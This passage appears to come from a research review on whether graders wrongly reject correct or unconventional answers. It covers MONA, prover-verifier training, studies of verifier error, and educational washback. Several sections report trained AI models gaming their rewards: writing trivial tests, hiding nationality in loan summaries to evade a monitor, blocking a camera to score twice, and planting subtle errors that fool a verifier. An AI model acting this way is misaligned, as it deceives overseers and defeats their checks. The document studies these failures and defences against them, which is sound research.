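Even a rough check helps a lot. Suppose the grader's check passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, 64 correct answers and 4 incorrect ones pass. An answer that passes is then 94% likely to be correct, so the grader should accept it. The total loss is 16 for the good answers rejected plus 36 for the bad ones accepted, at 9 each. That makes 52, compared with 80 if the grader rejects every answer. With this check, accepting the answers that pass is worthwhile once about 69% of unfamiliar answers are correct.

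At the other extreme, when nearly all unfamiliar answers are correct, the grader should stop relying on its check. If 99% are correct, an answer that fails the check still has a 96% chance of being correct, because the check rejects far more correct answers than wrong ones. Under the rule, the grader should accept even answers that look wrong to it once more than about 97% of unfamiliar answers are correct.

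This gives critics their best argument against strict marking, which is that it loses more good answers as systems become more capable. When half of a system's unfamiliar answers are correct, rejecting them all loses 50 good answers of every 100 to keep out 50 bad ones. When 89% are correct, it loses 89 to keep out 11, and under the rule graders should still reject them. Each lost answer may also be worth more when a more capable system produces it. If the harm assigned to a wrong rejection rose from 1 to 3, the threshold for accepting an answer would fall from 0.9 to 0.75.

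Defenders can reply that capability also makes mistakes more dangerous. If a wrong acceptance counted as a loss of 99 instead of 9, the threshold would rise to 0.99. They can also point out that p changes during training. If a grader accepts strange answers because they have usually been right, the model can earn reward with strange answers that are wrong, and the share of wrong ones may grow, much as wrong answers multiplied in Kenton and colleagues' trial. The grader also has to estimate p, which is hard when it can't judge the answers.

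### Approving steps in advance

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, builds this caution into training. It applies to tasks in which a model takes several steps, such as writing tests for a program and then writing the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for the rewards that come later, so for an action a in situation s it tries to maximise

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

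MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's forecast in their place:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

Suppose a familiar first step leads to 4 points later, and the overseer forecasts 4. A strange first step leads to 10 points, but the overseer sees no use in it and forecasts 0. Ordinary training favours the strange step by 10 to 4, while MONA favours the familiar one by 4 to 0. If the strange step was the start of a good plan, MONA loses 6 points. If the 10 points came from tampering with the scoring, MONA removes the incentive to tamper, even though the overseer never detected anything wrong.

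Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. One reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, followed by poor code that passed them. It got a high measured reward but scored low on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

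In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based on the rewritten version. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher more doubtfully, then used the difference to decide. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

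The third setting was a simple grid, monitored by a camera, in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead used a block to obstruct the camera and then collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but they still found a planning distance that gave good performance without the cheating.

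MONA works only if the forecasts stay independent of results. In another version of the loan test, the researchers let a fixed copy of a model make the final decision and used the outcome as the approval for the first step. The model writing the summaries went back to hiding nationality in them. An overseer who wants this protection therefore can't use a good result as evidence that a strange step was sound, even though a good result eventually vindicated Move 37.

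Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a move like that would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Their experiments don't measure this loss, because none of the three tasks centres on a good plan that an overseer would fail to recognise. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers to catch and correct most cheating, but systems have become much more capable since then.

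Overseers can reduce the loss of good answers by choosing how to make their forecasts. The strictest overseer approves only steps they could use to finish the task themselves. A less strict one approves any step whose value they can see, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. An overseer could also pay a research team or set up a prediction market to assess steps that one person can't follow. But traders in that market might notice the hidden nationality signals, correctly predict a high reward and lead the overseer to approve the cheating.

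MONA also can't help when a model can cheat in a single step, for example by flattering a user in one reply or writing code that contains the expected test results.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Another response is to train the model to explain itself, as examiners expect of candidates. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family for correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes and took longer.

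The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger prover wrote solutions in one of two roles, "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned reward for solutions that convinced the verifier, provided they were correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so its training data contained many of the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

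The version that worked best deliberately rejected some correct solutions. A solution that the verifier scored below its group's average got a reward of −1, even if the prover was in the helpful role and the solution was correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that always rewarded correct solutions more than incorrect ones in the helpful role, but training went less well. This was perhaps because the two roles developed obviously different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. The researchers note that they may not have chosen the best settings for this version.

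By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy for people to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. They may have overestimated it, because the prover had to work out each problem in the same text that people would check. A model could instead solve the problem by any method, and a second model could turn the result into a readable explanation.

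A grader that rewards readability can also reward readable mistakes. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious errors. Later ones might contain a single wrong equation in an otherwise orderly argument, and people caught fewer of them, although the researchers warn that this part of the human trial had design flaws. The helpful prover couldn't earn reward this way because its answers were checked against known ones. When the researchers removed that check and rewarded provers only for the verifier's score, provers in the early rounds learned to convince the verifier with wrong answers, and the researchers stopped each round after accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier usually delayed the drop in accuracy, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the solutions became easier for people to judge.

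Later research addresses the same difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues let a model explain a step before the overseer approves it, but warn that this makes cheating within a single step more likely. Kenton and colleagues had models debate in front of a weak judge to help the judge find faults in persuasive answers. This reduced the exploitation they had seen when the judge worked alone.

The size of the gap between the two models also mattered. Kirchner and colleagues got similar results with verifiers whose initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. Poor settings might explain this, but the researchers also suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check the work. A separate model that writes explanations wouldn't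 solve that problem unless it could make the argument simple enough for the verifier to check.

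## Do graders reject more correct answers as the work gets harder for them?

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a verifier can be too limited to check the work it receives. Such a verifier might reject correct solutions it can't follow, or accept incorrect ones whose errors it can't find. Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, mostly in mathematics, where they can establish the right answer independently.

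Graders tend to reject more correct answers when a problem is too hard for them. If they can handle the problem but a stronger model writes the answers, they reject few correct answers and accept many more wrong ones.

### Problems the grader can't solve

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 language models, from one with 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, answer the same problems and then each grade answers from all 15. The set included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that mostly test logical reasoning in ordinary language. The graders read each problem and response without a reference answer, wrote out their reasoning and judged the response correct or incorrect.

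The researchers measured difficulty by having each model answer each problem 64 times and averaging the share of correct answers across the models. They split the problems into four equal groups, from hardest to easiest. A checker that wrongly rejects answers can make a problem look harder than it is, so they rechecked rejected mathematics answers in several ways, including having two language models compare them with the reference answer.

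The graders rejected a larger share of the correct answers as the problems got harder. This happened in all three subjects and across the model families, and rejection rates varied more among hard problems than among easy ones. The share of incorrect answers that the graders caught did not change consistently with difficulty. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict also rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, but they caught fewer mistakes on those problems as well.

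One likely reason is that graders compare responses with their own answers, which are often wrong on hard problems. To look for this in GPT-4o's grading, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 correct responses at each level of difficulty. Whenever GPT-4o rejected one, another model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked its reasoning for mistakes GPT-4o had made while working out at least part of its own solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained such a mistake.

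That leaves about six in ten unexplained. GPT-4o may have misread those responses or objected to steps that were fine. The 39.1% is also only an association, because GPT-4.1-mini was given the correct answer and counted any reasoning that contradicted it as a mistake. It would therefore flag both a grader that started from a different answer and one that first judged the response wrong and then argued for a different answer.

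This way of grading can go badly wrong on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options, A is right, and the grader has settled on B. The grader rejects every response that chose A. If the wrong responses divide evenly between B and C, it accepts half of them. J, the measure of how well marks separate correct answers from incorrect ones, is then 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so training on these marks would teach the model a wrong answer. With ten options, the grader would accept only one wrong response in nine, and J would be about −0.11. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for why the graders did worse than chance on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which have only three options.

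If graders reject right answers because they get the problem wrong themselves, better solvers should be better graders. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and others, 2025), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that a judge's performance changes significantly depending on whether it can answer the question. Zhou and colleagues' own results agree overall, but not for hard problems. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy rose steadily with the grader's own ability on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at about 0.65, or a J of 0.3, on hard mathematics problems.

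In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both graded with a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. The researchers think that even the best solvers in the study weren't good enough at these problems for the difference to improve their grading. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's graders can solve many problems that counted as hard then. The finding applies to problems near the limit of a grader's ability, wherever that limit is.

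### Right answers with faulty working

Some of the rejections that looked wrong were probably justified. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as correct if its final answer was right, but they told the graders to identify any mistakes. A response can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, as when a pupil crosses out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and a careful grader should object to that.

Faulty reasoning seems to be more common on hard problems. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers read a model's solutions to 100 competition problems, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. Of the solutions with a correct final answer, fewer than 5% had faulty or incomplete reasoning at the easiest level, compared with 30% at the hardest. The figure for the hardest level comes from at most 20 solutions. The researchers also estimated that the reasoning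 was faulty in 30% of cases where the model found the correct answer only once in 256 attempts, which suggests that a rare correct answer is more likely to be a fluke.

Later models also reach correct final answers without valid proofs, some more often than others. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had expert judges check full solutions to problems with a definite final answer. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

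Faults on this scale could change the result a great deal. Suppose a grader rejects 40 of 100 responses with right final answers, and 30 of the 100 have faulty working. A count based on final answers puts the rate of wrong rejections at 40%. If the grader caught all 30 faulty responses, it wrongly rejected only 10 of the 70 sound ones, or 14%. If it caught none of them, it wrongly rejected 40 of the 70, or 57%.

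Official marks can be wrong even when the people who gave them read the whole argument. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a manual review of olympiad proofs that the dataset's annotators had marked correct but a deliberately strict checking method had rejected. When GPT-5 mini or a stronger model did the checking, most of these rejections identified critical errors that the annotators had missed, though smaller models rejected many sound proofs. A disagreement between a strong grader and the official mark is therefore weak evidence that the grader is wrong, and studies that treat it as proof will overstate how often strong graders reject correct work.

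These corrections probably reduce the effect of difficulty without removing it. Graders that solve a problem incorrectly have a reason to reject the right answer, and Zhou and colleagues found that such graders did reject right answers.

### The same problems, answered by stronger models

The alignment argument concerns a model that is more capable than its grader, which isn't quite the same as a grader facing a hard problem. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of model capability separately by comparing how each grader treated answers from all 15 models. To keep the difficulty equal, they measured how often graders accepted correct answers only on problems that every model had solved at least once, and how often graders caught mistakes only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

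In this test, most graders accepted more than 70% of correct answers from every writer, and the rate approached 100% for the strongest writers. If graders were more suspicious of correct answers from writers more capable than themselves, the rate should have fallen as the writers got stronger.

Instead, the graders became much worse at catching mistakes. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the incorrect answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Even if it had accepted every correct answer from both models, its J would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.17. Nearly all the graders got worse in the same way, in all three subjects.

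Zhou and colleagues give examples of why this happens. A weak model's wrong solution often contradicts itself, which gives the grader a reason to reject it. A strong model's wrong solution may miss a case early on but stay consistent from there. The same consistency in a strong model's correct answers may explain why graders accept them so readily.

This finding deserves as much weight as the one about difficulty, but the comparison of correct answers included only problems that every model had solved at least once. It therefore left out problems that only the strongest model can solve, where a capable system is most likely to have knowledge its grader lacks and the grader's own answer is most likely to be wrong.

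Other studies also find graders too lenient. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* compared solving with grading across several model families and found that models are more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones. They were often worse at grading a task than at doing it, and they graded better with explicit criteria.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well 29 graders judged each step of solutions to very difficult open-ended mathematics problems. Some models that scored above 60% on an earlier test of this kind scored below 20% on this one. The weaker graders couldn't find the mistakes and marked nearly every step correct, so they hadn't become stricter.

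Hard problems made graders reject right answers in one study and accept almost anything in another. This may be because the graders had different things to compare the work with. If a question has a short final answer, a grader can produce its own and has a reason to reject work that reaches a different one. A grader reading a long argument it couldn't have produced has no answer of its own to compare, and will probably accept each step unless it notices a specific fault. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, a weak grader is most likely to reject a correct answer when it has reached a definite but wrong answer of its own.

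### Programs that compare answers

An answer checker doesn't try to solve the problem, so difficulty can affect it only through the form of the answer. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a checker called Prime Verifier on more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A small reasoning model answered each problem four times, and the checker rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. The researchers had two language models compare each rejected answer with the reference answer, and counted the rejection as wrong only if both models judged the answer correct. By that test, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual review of 200 of those 87,000 found one incorrect answer.

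The 38.5% is the share of the checker's rejections that were wrong. The share of correct answers it rejected is much lower. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, and if nearly all of them were in the required format, the checker accepted about 774,000. Assuming those were correct, adding the 87,000 it wrongly rejected gives 861,000 correct answers, so it rejected roughly 10% of them. This is close to the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi report for a rule checker on MATH-500.

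The most common cause of these rejections was language, where either the answer or the reference contained ordinary words. Formatting was second and notation third, such as an answer written as an interval when the reference used an inequality. Few of the rejections involved original thinking.

Xin tested four checkers on answers rewritten without changing their meaning. No one had to solve a problem, so the test completely separates form from difficulty. One widely used checker accepted every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4 for 1/2, but rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets. Sets come up more often in advanced work, so harder mathematics could cause more rejections in this way. However, the checker rejected almost the same share of answers when only the spacing or punctuation changed. Sets and intervals together made up 0.1% of the answers in the collections Xin used, so they can explain very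 little of a checker's overall error rate there.

Automatic checks also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's four checkers allowed a difference of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one, but only when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Xin cites a 2026 study by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that developers use to test coding models. For 28.5% of the problems, the tests accepted an incorrect solution.

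A checker that rejects a constant share of correct answers can still become a bigger obstacle as the model improves. Suppose it rejects 10% of correct answers and every incorrect one.

| Share of the model's answers that are correct | Correct answers rejected, per 100 answers | Incorrect answers rejected, per 100 answers | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
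| 80% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |

As a model improves, a larger share of a checker's rejections are wrong, even if the checker treats advanced answers no worse than others. Nearly all rejections are correct when the model is right half the time, but nearly all are the checker's errors by the time it is right 99% of the time. This may partly explain why *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* found that the harm from rule checkers' wrong rejections becomes more pronounced as the model in training gets stronger.

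Xu and colleagues also measured how repairing the errors affects training. They first trained two Qwen models on 5,000 hard questions, using only Prime Verifier to mark the answers. Early on, the checker marked every answer wrong for about 50% of the questions, but the model had actually failed to produce a correct answer for only about 35%. The model could learn nothing from the 15% of questions that it had answered correctly at least once but got no credit for, because every answer to them got the same mark.

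They then built TinyV, a small language model that rechecks only the answers Prime Verifier rejects, and trained the two models again on questions where correct answers had been rejected. TinyV added about 6% overhead. The table shows the share of test questions each model answered correctly after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
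|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with hard-to-check answers | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The gains are large only for answers that are hard to check. On the other tests, the changes range from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.8. The researchers chose training questions whose correct answers were likely to be rejected, so the benefit would probably have been smaller with an ordinary set. They also used Prime Verifier to mark the last three tests in the table. A model trained with TinyV has less incentive to write its answers in the form Prime Verifier accepts, so it may have lost marks on those tests for correct answers.

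### Marking schemes and good proofs

Proofs are closer to what the critics complain about, because a valid proof can take a route the grader didn't expect. If a reference solution or marking scheme ties graders to the expected route, graders who are given one should take marks off good proofs.

Ma and colleagues found the opposite on average. They compared o3's marks for 435 competition proofs with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. For proofs that deserved 5 to 7 points out of 7, o3 gave 0.8 points more with these materials. For proofs that deserved 0 to 2, its marks without them were about 1.7 points too high. Without the materials, o3 couldn't judge how complete a proof was, so its marks bunched towards the middle of the scale and the best proofs lost points.

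The table shows how far each grader's average mark was above or below the experts' average, in points out of 7.

| Grader | No materials | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, all four graders were too generous, and GPT-4o, the weakest, was the most generous. *Hard2Verify* also found that weak graders mostly let bad arguments through. The marking scheme corrected most of this generosity, and on its own it made o3 and GPT-5 slightly too harsh. Adding the reference solution raised their marks again. If they had simply been checking for a match, seeing the full expected solution should have made them harsher.

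None of this rules out a penalty for unusual proofs. Most good proofs may have followed roughly the expected route, and Ma and colleagues didn't report separate results for those that didn't. Their comparison of strict and flexible instructions comes closer to isolating the penalty, because the proofs, grader and materials stayed the same. The strict instructions lowered o3's average mark by about 0.3 points.

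An average drop of 0.3 points out of 7 can hide a large loss for a few proofs. If the stricter instructions affected only one proof in ten, those proofs would have lost an average of 3 points, or 1.5 if they affected one in five. But the instructions may also have lowered the scores of weak proofs that deserved it, so the whole drop can't be counted as a penalty for valid alternatives.

The researchers also examined the errors of their best grader, which combined five marking attempts by o3. They looked at 50 solutions on which at least two of the attempts differed from the experts' marks by two points or more. The grader gave too little credit about as often as too much. When it marked too low, it had commonly penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice or required justification for very small steps. Unfamiliar methods were not among these common causes.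 When it marked too high, it had sometimes rewarded a sophisticated approach whose central claim was false, so an unusual method can raise a mark as well as lower it.

In another test, o3 agreed less with the experts when it was given a different marking scheme from theirs. The experts were free to depart from their scheme, but it may still have influenced what they counted as progress. If so, a grader given the same scheme would agree with them partly because the scheme had influenced both. The replacement schemes may also have been worse, since the researchers had refined the original method with feedback from experts.

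Typicality bias would lead a grader to prefer proofs written in its own style, and the evidence for that is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high, but o3 marked its own 0.37 points too low. All three grader models in this comparison were least generous to o3's proofs, which were the best overall. The scoring limit could explain this without any bias against better proofs, because a proof that deserves 6 out of 7 can gain at most one point from an over-generous grader, while one that deserves 1 can gain six.

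### Human experts

Human experts supply the correct marks in most of these studies, which makes their own wrong rejections hard to count. Dekoninck and colleagues offer an indirect estimate. Their 13 judges, who had all taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked 5,062 proofs written by language models. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If every judge makes a mistake with the same probability p, and the mistakes are independent, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

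0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives a p of about 5%. For comparison, GPT-5's verdicts matched the human verdicts 90.8% of the time, about as often as the judges matched each other.

The 5% includes both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a fault in the proof and wrongly accepted it. Wrong rejections that a second judge would correct therefore seem to have been uncommon. But the method can't detect a mistake that both judges make. If two judges trained on the same competitions both rejected a valid but strange argument, the calculation would count that as agreement.

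The judges could also decline to mark a proof they found too complex or convoluted. This is a sensible rule for building a reliable dataset, and the grader in a training run would benefit from a similar option. But it also means the 5% figure may exclude some of the proofs most likely to confuse an expert.

AlphaGo's Move 37, like the pyramid question, became famous because the experts turned out to be wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often experts are wrong.

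To measure how often experts reject correct work for being unusual, researchers would need correct proofs of the same results, some using familiar methods and some using unfamiliar ones, and a record of which ones the experts failed. Xin made the equivalent comparison for the form of an answer, and Ma and colleagues' change of instructions is a rough substitute for varying the method. Zhou and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the writer and the grader, but didn't sort the answers by how conventional they were. Separating the effects of difficulty and unconventionality would be hard even in a study designed for it, because an unfamiliar method makes a proof harder to mark even when the problem is easy.

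## Do learners stop attempting what graders reject?

Daniel Lowen lost one mark on the PSAT when his correct answer was marked wrong. The loss is larger if a student, or a model in training, then gives up the way of thinking that produced the answer. Education researchers have studied how tests influence teaching for decades, and machine learning researchers have measured how training reduces the variety of a model's answers. Both have found narrowing, though in schools its extent depends heavily on the teacher and the design of the test. Models can lose variety even when every answer is graded correctly. None of the studies described below tracks what happens to a sound method once a grader starts rejecting it, so that part of the answer has to be inferred.

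### Washback

Language teachers call the influence of a test on teaching and learning washback. Many of them assumed that bad tests lead to bad teaching and good tests to good teaching. Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall, who studied language testing, questioned this in their 1993 paper *Does Washback Exist?* and broke the general claim into separate, testable hypotheses. *A critical review of five language washback studies from 1995-2007* reprints the list, which starts with the broad claims that a test will influence teaching and that it will influence learning. It then separates what teachers teach from how they teach it, and what learners learn from how they learn it. Other hypotheses cover the speed, order and depth of teaching and learning, people's attitudes, and whether washback depends on the test having important consequences.

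An exam can change what teachers teach, how they teach or how much students learn without changing the other two. A school might respond to a new listening exam by playing recordings every week, while the teacher still lectures from the front of the room and students learn no more than before.

The psychologist Samuel Messick connected washback to validity, roughly whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. His *Validity and Washback in Language Testing* (1996) traced harmful washback to two faults. A test can measure too little of a skill, or it can reward something irrelevant to the skill. In either case, a student who prepares sensibly for the test practises the wrong thing. Multiple-choice writing tests have the first fault. As ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* points out, students taking them look for errors in other people's sentences and never write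 their own. A rubric that gave marks for the number of paragraphs would have the second fault.

An answer key that accepts only one of two valid methods leaves part of the skill unmeasured and rewards students for guessing which method the examiner had in mind.

Messick also wanted evidence that the test had caused a change in teaching before anyone called the change washback. Teachers change their lessons for many reasons, and a bad lesson before an exam may have nothing to do with the exam.

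### What happens in classrooms

In *Examining Washback*, Wall and Alderson (1992) studied how Sri Lanka's O-Level English exam affected lessons. The exam clearly influenced the content of lessons, but Wall and Alderson found little sign that it changed how teachers taught. According to Glover's review of washback research, teachers limited their lessons to what the exam tested and spent more time on reading and writing.

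A small American study shows why the two are worth separating. Alderson (1998) describes how he and Liz Hamp-Lyons watched two teachers who each taught both ordinary English classes and classes preparing students for TOEFL, a widely used test of English as a foreign language. When they pooled the two teachers' lessons, the test seemed to have a strong effect. The TOEFL classes had more practice tests and more teacher talk, and much less pair work and laughter.

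Alderson and Hamp-Lyons found a different pattern when they looked at each teacher separately. The first gave far more tests in his TOEFL classes than in his other classes, but the second never gave a test in any class. The second teacher's TOEFL class had as much laughter as the first teacher's ordinary class. The researchers concluded that the teachers differed from each other at least as much as TOEFL classes differed from ordinary ones.

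The TOEFL classes also had up to 30 students, compared with 12 to 16 in the ordinary classes, which could by itself explain some of the lecturing. Many teachers said what they liked most about teaching TOEFL was not having to plan lessons or mark homework, though the test didn't require them to stop doing either.

Alderson also reports on a much larger set of observations, of 118 English classes taught by 107 teachers in Hungary. The national school-leaving exam concentrated on grammar and translation and had no listening test. Students in Year 12 did less listening and reading than younger students and more grammar and translation, as the washback hypothesis predicts. But grammar took up a lot of the lessons in earlier years too. Either teachers were preparing students for the exam years in advance, or they would have taught much the same way without it.

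Governments have introduced exams to change lessons. Sri Lanka added a speaking assessment to encourage schools to teach speaking, which Umashankar studied in *Washback effects of speaking assessment of teaching English in Sri Lankan schools*. Al Hinai studied a new English exam in Oman through a national survey of teachers, classroom observations and interviews, and found that a new exam doesn't always change teaching in the way its designers want. *Examination preparation or effective teaching* drew on 55 lesson observations of four primary school teachers in China and found that the influence of exams varied between teachers.

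The broadest summary comes from the United States. In *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control*, Au (2007) combined 49 qualitative studies of tests that had serious consequences for students, teachers or schools. The studies relied on methods such as interviews and observation, and Au recorded the changes each one reported.

| Aspect of teaching | Studies reporting narrowing | Studies reporting the opposite |
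|---|---|---|
| Content | Less content: 34 (69%) | More content: 14 (29%) |
| Form of knowledge | Split into test-sized pieces: 24 (49%) | More connected: 10 (20%) |
| Teaching style | More teacher-centred: 32 (65%) | More student-centred: 6 (12%) |

Some studies appear on both sides of a row because the teachers in them added one topic and cut another. The changes tended to occur together. Of the 28 studies that reported all three kinds of change, 21 reported all three narrowing effects and 6 reported all three opposite effects.

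The good cases depended a lot on the tests. New York's history exam included an essay based on historical documents, so teachers could prepare students by teaching them to interpret documents instead of drilling them on a fixed list of facts. For *Limiting the Unintended Consequences of High-Stakes Testing*, Yeh (2005) interviewed 61 Minnesota teachers and administrators, who thought the state's tests matched the curriculum well. Au adds that the teachers didn't feel the tests encouraged rote memorisation.

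Au warns that most of the researchers had set out to study changes caused by tests, so places where nothing changed are likely to be missing. Only two of the 49 studies reported no change. His percentages therefore don't estimate how often tests narrow teaching. Many of the studies also didn't make clear whether the changes lasted all year or only for the weeks before the test.

More importantly, much of the narrowing had nothing to do with how anyone marked the answers. A Colorado teacher in one of the studies explained that the district had told schools to focus on reading, writing and mathematics, so science and social studies didn't get taught. The stakes and the choice of subjects explain that decision, and a school under the same pressure would drop science even if markers graded every reading paper perfectly.

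Phelps (2011) reviewed 244 qualitative studies going back to the early twentieth century and reports that 93% found that testing had a positive effect on student achievement. Some of those effects were only inferred, and he rated some of the studies as low in rigour. His count is very different from Au's, but both can be right, because students who spend more time on tested material may well learn more of it and less of everything else.

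### Writing to the rubric

Writing is a closer match for the problem of unconventional answers, because a marker can read an original essay and mark it down. Thomas Newkirk (2000) complained that state testing was pulling American teachers towards "prompt-and-rubric" instruction, and asked whether the standards movement would make satire obsolete. Satirists argue for things they don't believe, so a marker who has to judge whether an essay "states a clear position" may not know how to score satire.

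Mabry (1999) argues in *Writing to the Rubric* that standardised scoring makes markers more consistent and lets officials compare schools, but that standardised writing isn't good writing, because good writing needs individual expression.

Unlike Newkirk and Mabry, who were making arguments, George Hillocks studied what teachers did. His 2002 study covered writing tests and writing instruction in Texas, Illinois, New York, Oregon and Kentucky. According to Au's summary, states with badly designed tests promoted a mechanical five-paragraph essay, and teachers adapted their lessons to it. Au also cites Hillocks as finding the opposite, that some teachers concentrated on the process of writing instead of a step-by-step formula. Since all five states tested writing, testing alone can't explain the formulaic teaching. The design of the test probably mattered, although the states will have differed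 in other ways too. In another of Au's studies, a Massachusetts teacher compared the work to "paint-by-numbers" and said that students were learning to follow a format.

This is good evidence that teachers and students write for the marker, but it doesn't show that markers were rejecting good unconventional essays. A student can have a sensible reason to use a formula even when the marking is accurate. Suppose a student has only one attempt and needs 60 to pass. The five-paragraph essay always gets 65, while a more ambitious essay averages 75 but deservedly gets less than 60 one time in five. Because a single mark below 60 means failing, a student who mainly wants to pass will write the five-paragraph essay, even though the ambitious one scores higher on average.

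The newest study of rubrics also finds that their effects depend heavily on the teacher. In *Assessment for learning or assessment for scoring?*, Phuong, Le and Pham (2025) interviewed nine lecturers who taught English at two Vietnamese institutions and used analytic rubrics, which give a separate score for each criterion. The lecturers reported that rubrics often made expectations clearer and helped students check their own work, but sometimes led to formulaic writing when they weren't properly built into teaching. New lecturers tended to apply rubrics rigidly to produce a score, while more experienced ones used them to help students learn, as far as their institutions allowed. Because the study relies on lecturers' impressions, it can't show how much the students' writing changed.

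*The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write* describes an experiment in which eighth-grade students wrote three essays, either with or without rubrics. The students given rubrics scored higher on average on only one of the three essays, but by the end they could name more of the criteria that markers used. Students do pick up what graders look for, then, although knowing it didn't reliably raise their scores. We also can't tell from scores whether the essays became more alike.

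### Loss of variety in trained models

Researchers can study a model's habits more directly, because they can ask it the same question hundreds of times and compare the answers. They often report pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. A model that uses several approaches has an advantage on pass@k, because one may work where another fails.

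*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes exploration collapse, a common problem in reinforcement learning in which the model settles early on a few dominant ways of reasoning. Its pass@1 improves, but its answers become less varied and pass@k gains little.

An invented example shows how the two scores can move in opposite directions. A model has two methods for a set of 100 problems. Method A solves 60, and method B solves 50, including 30 that A can't. If the model picks a method at random each time, its pass@1 is 55%. Given eight attempts at each problem, it solves about 90%, since it will almost certainly try both methods. If training leaves it with only method A, pass@1 rises to 60% but pass@8 falls to 60%, even though the grader marked every answer accurately. The model could have avoided the loss by learning which problems need method B, but its developers couldn't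 tell from a rising pass@1 whether it had.

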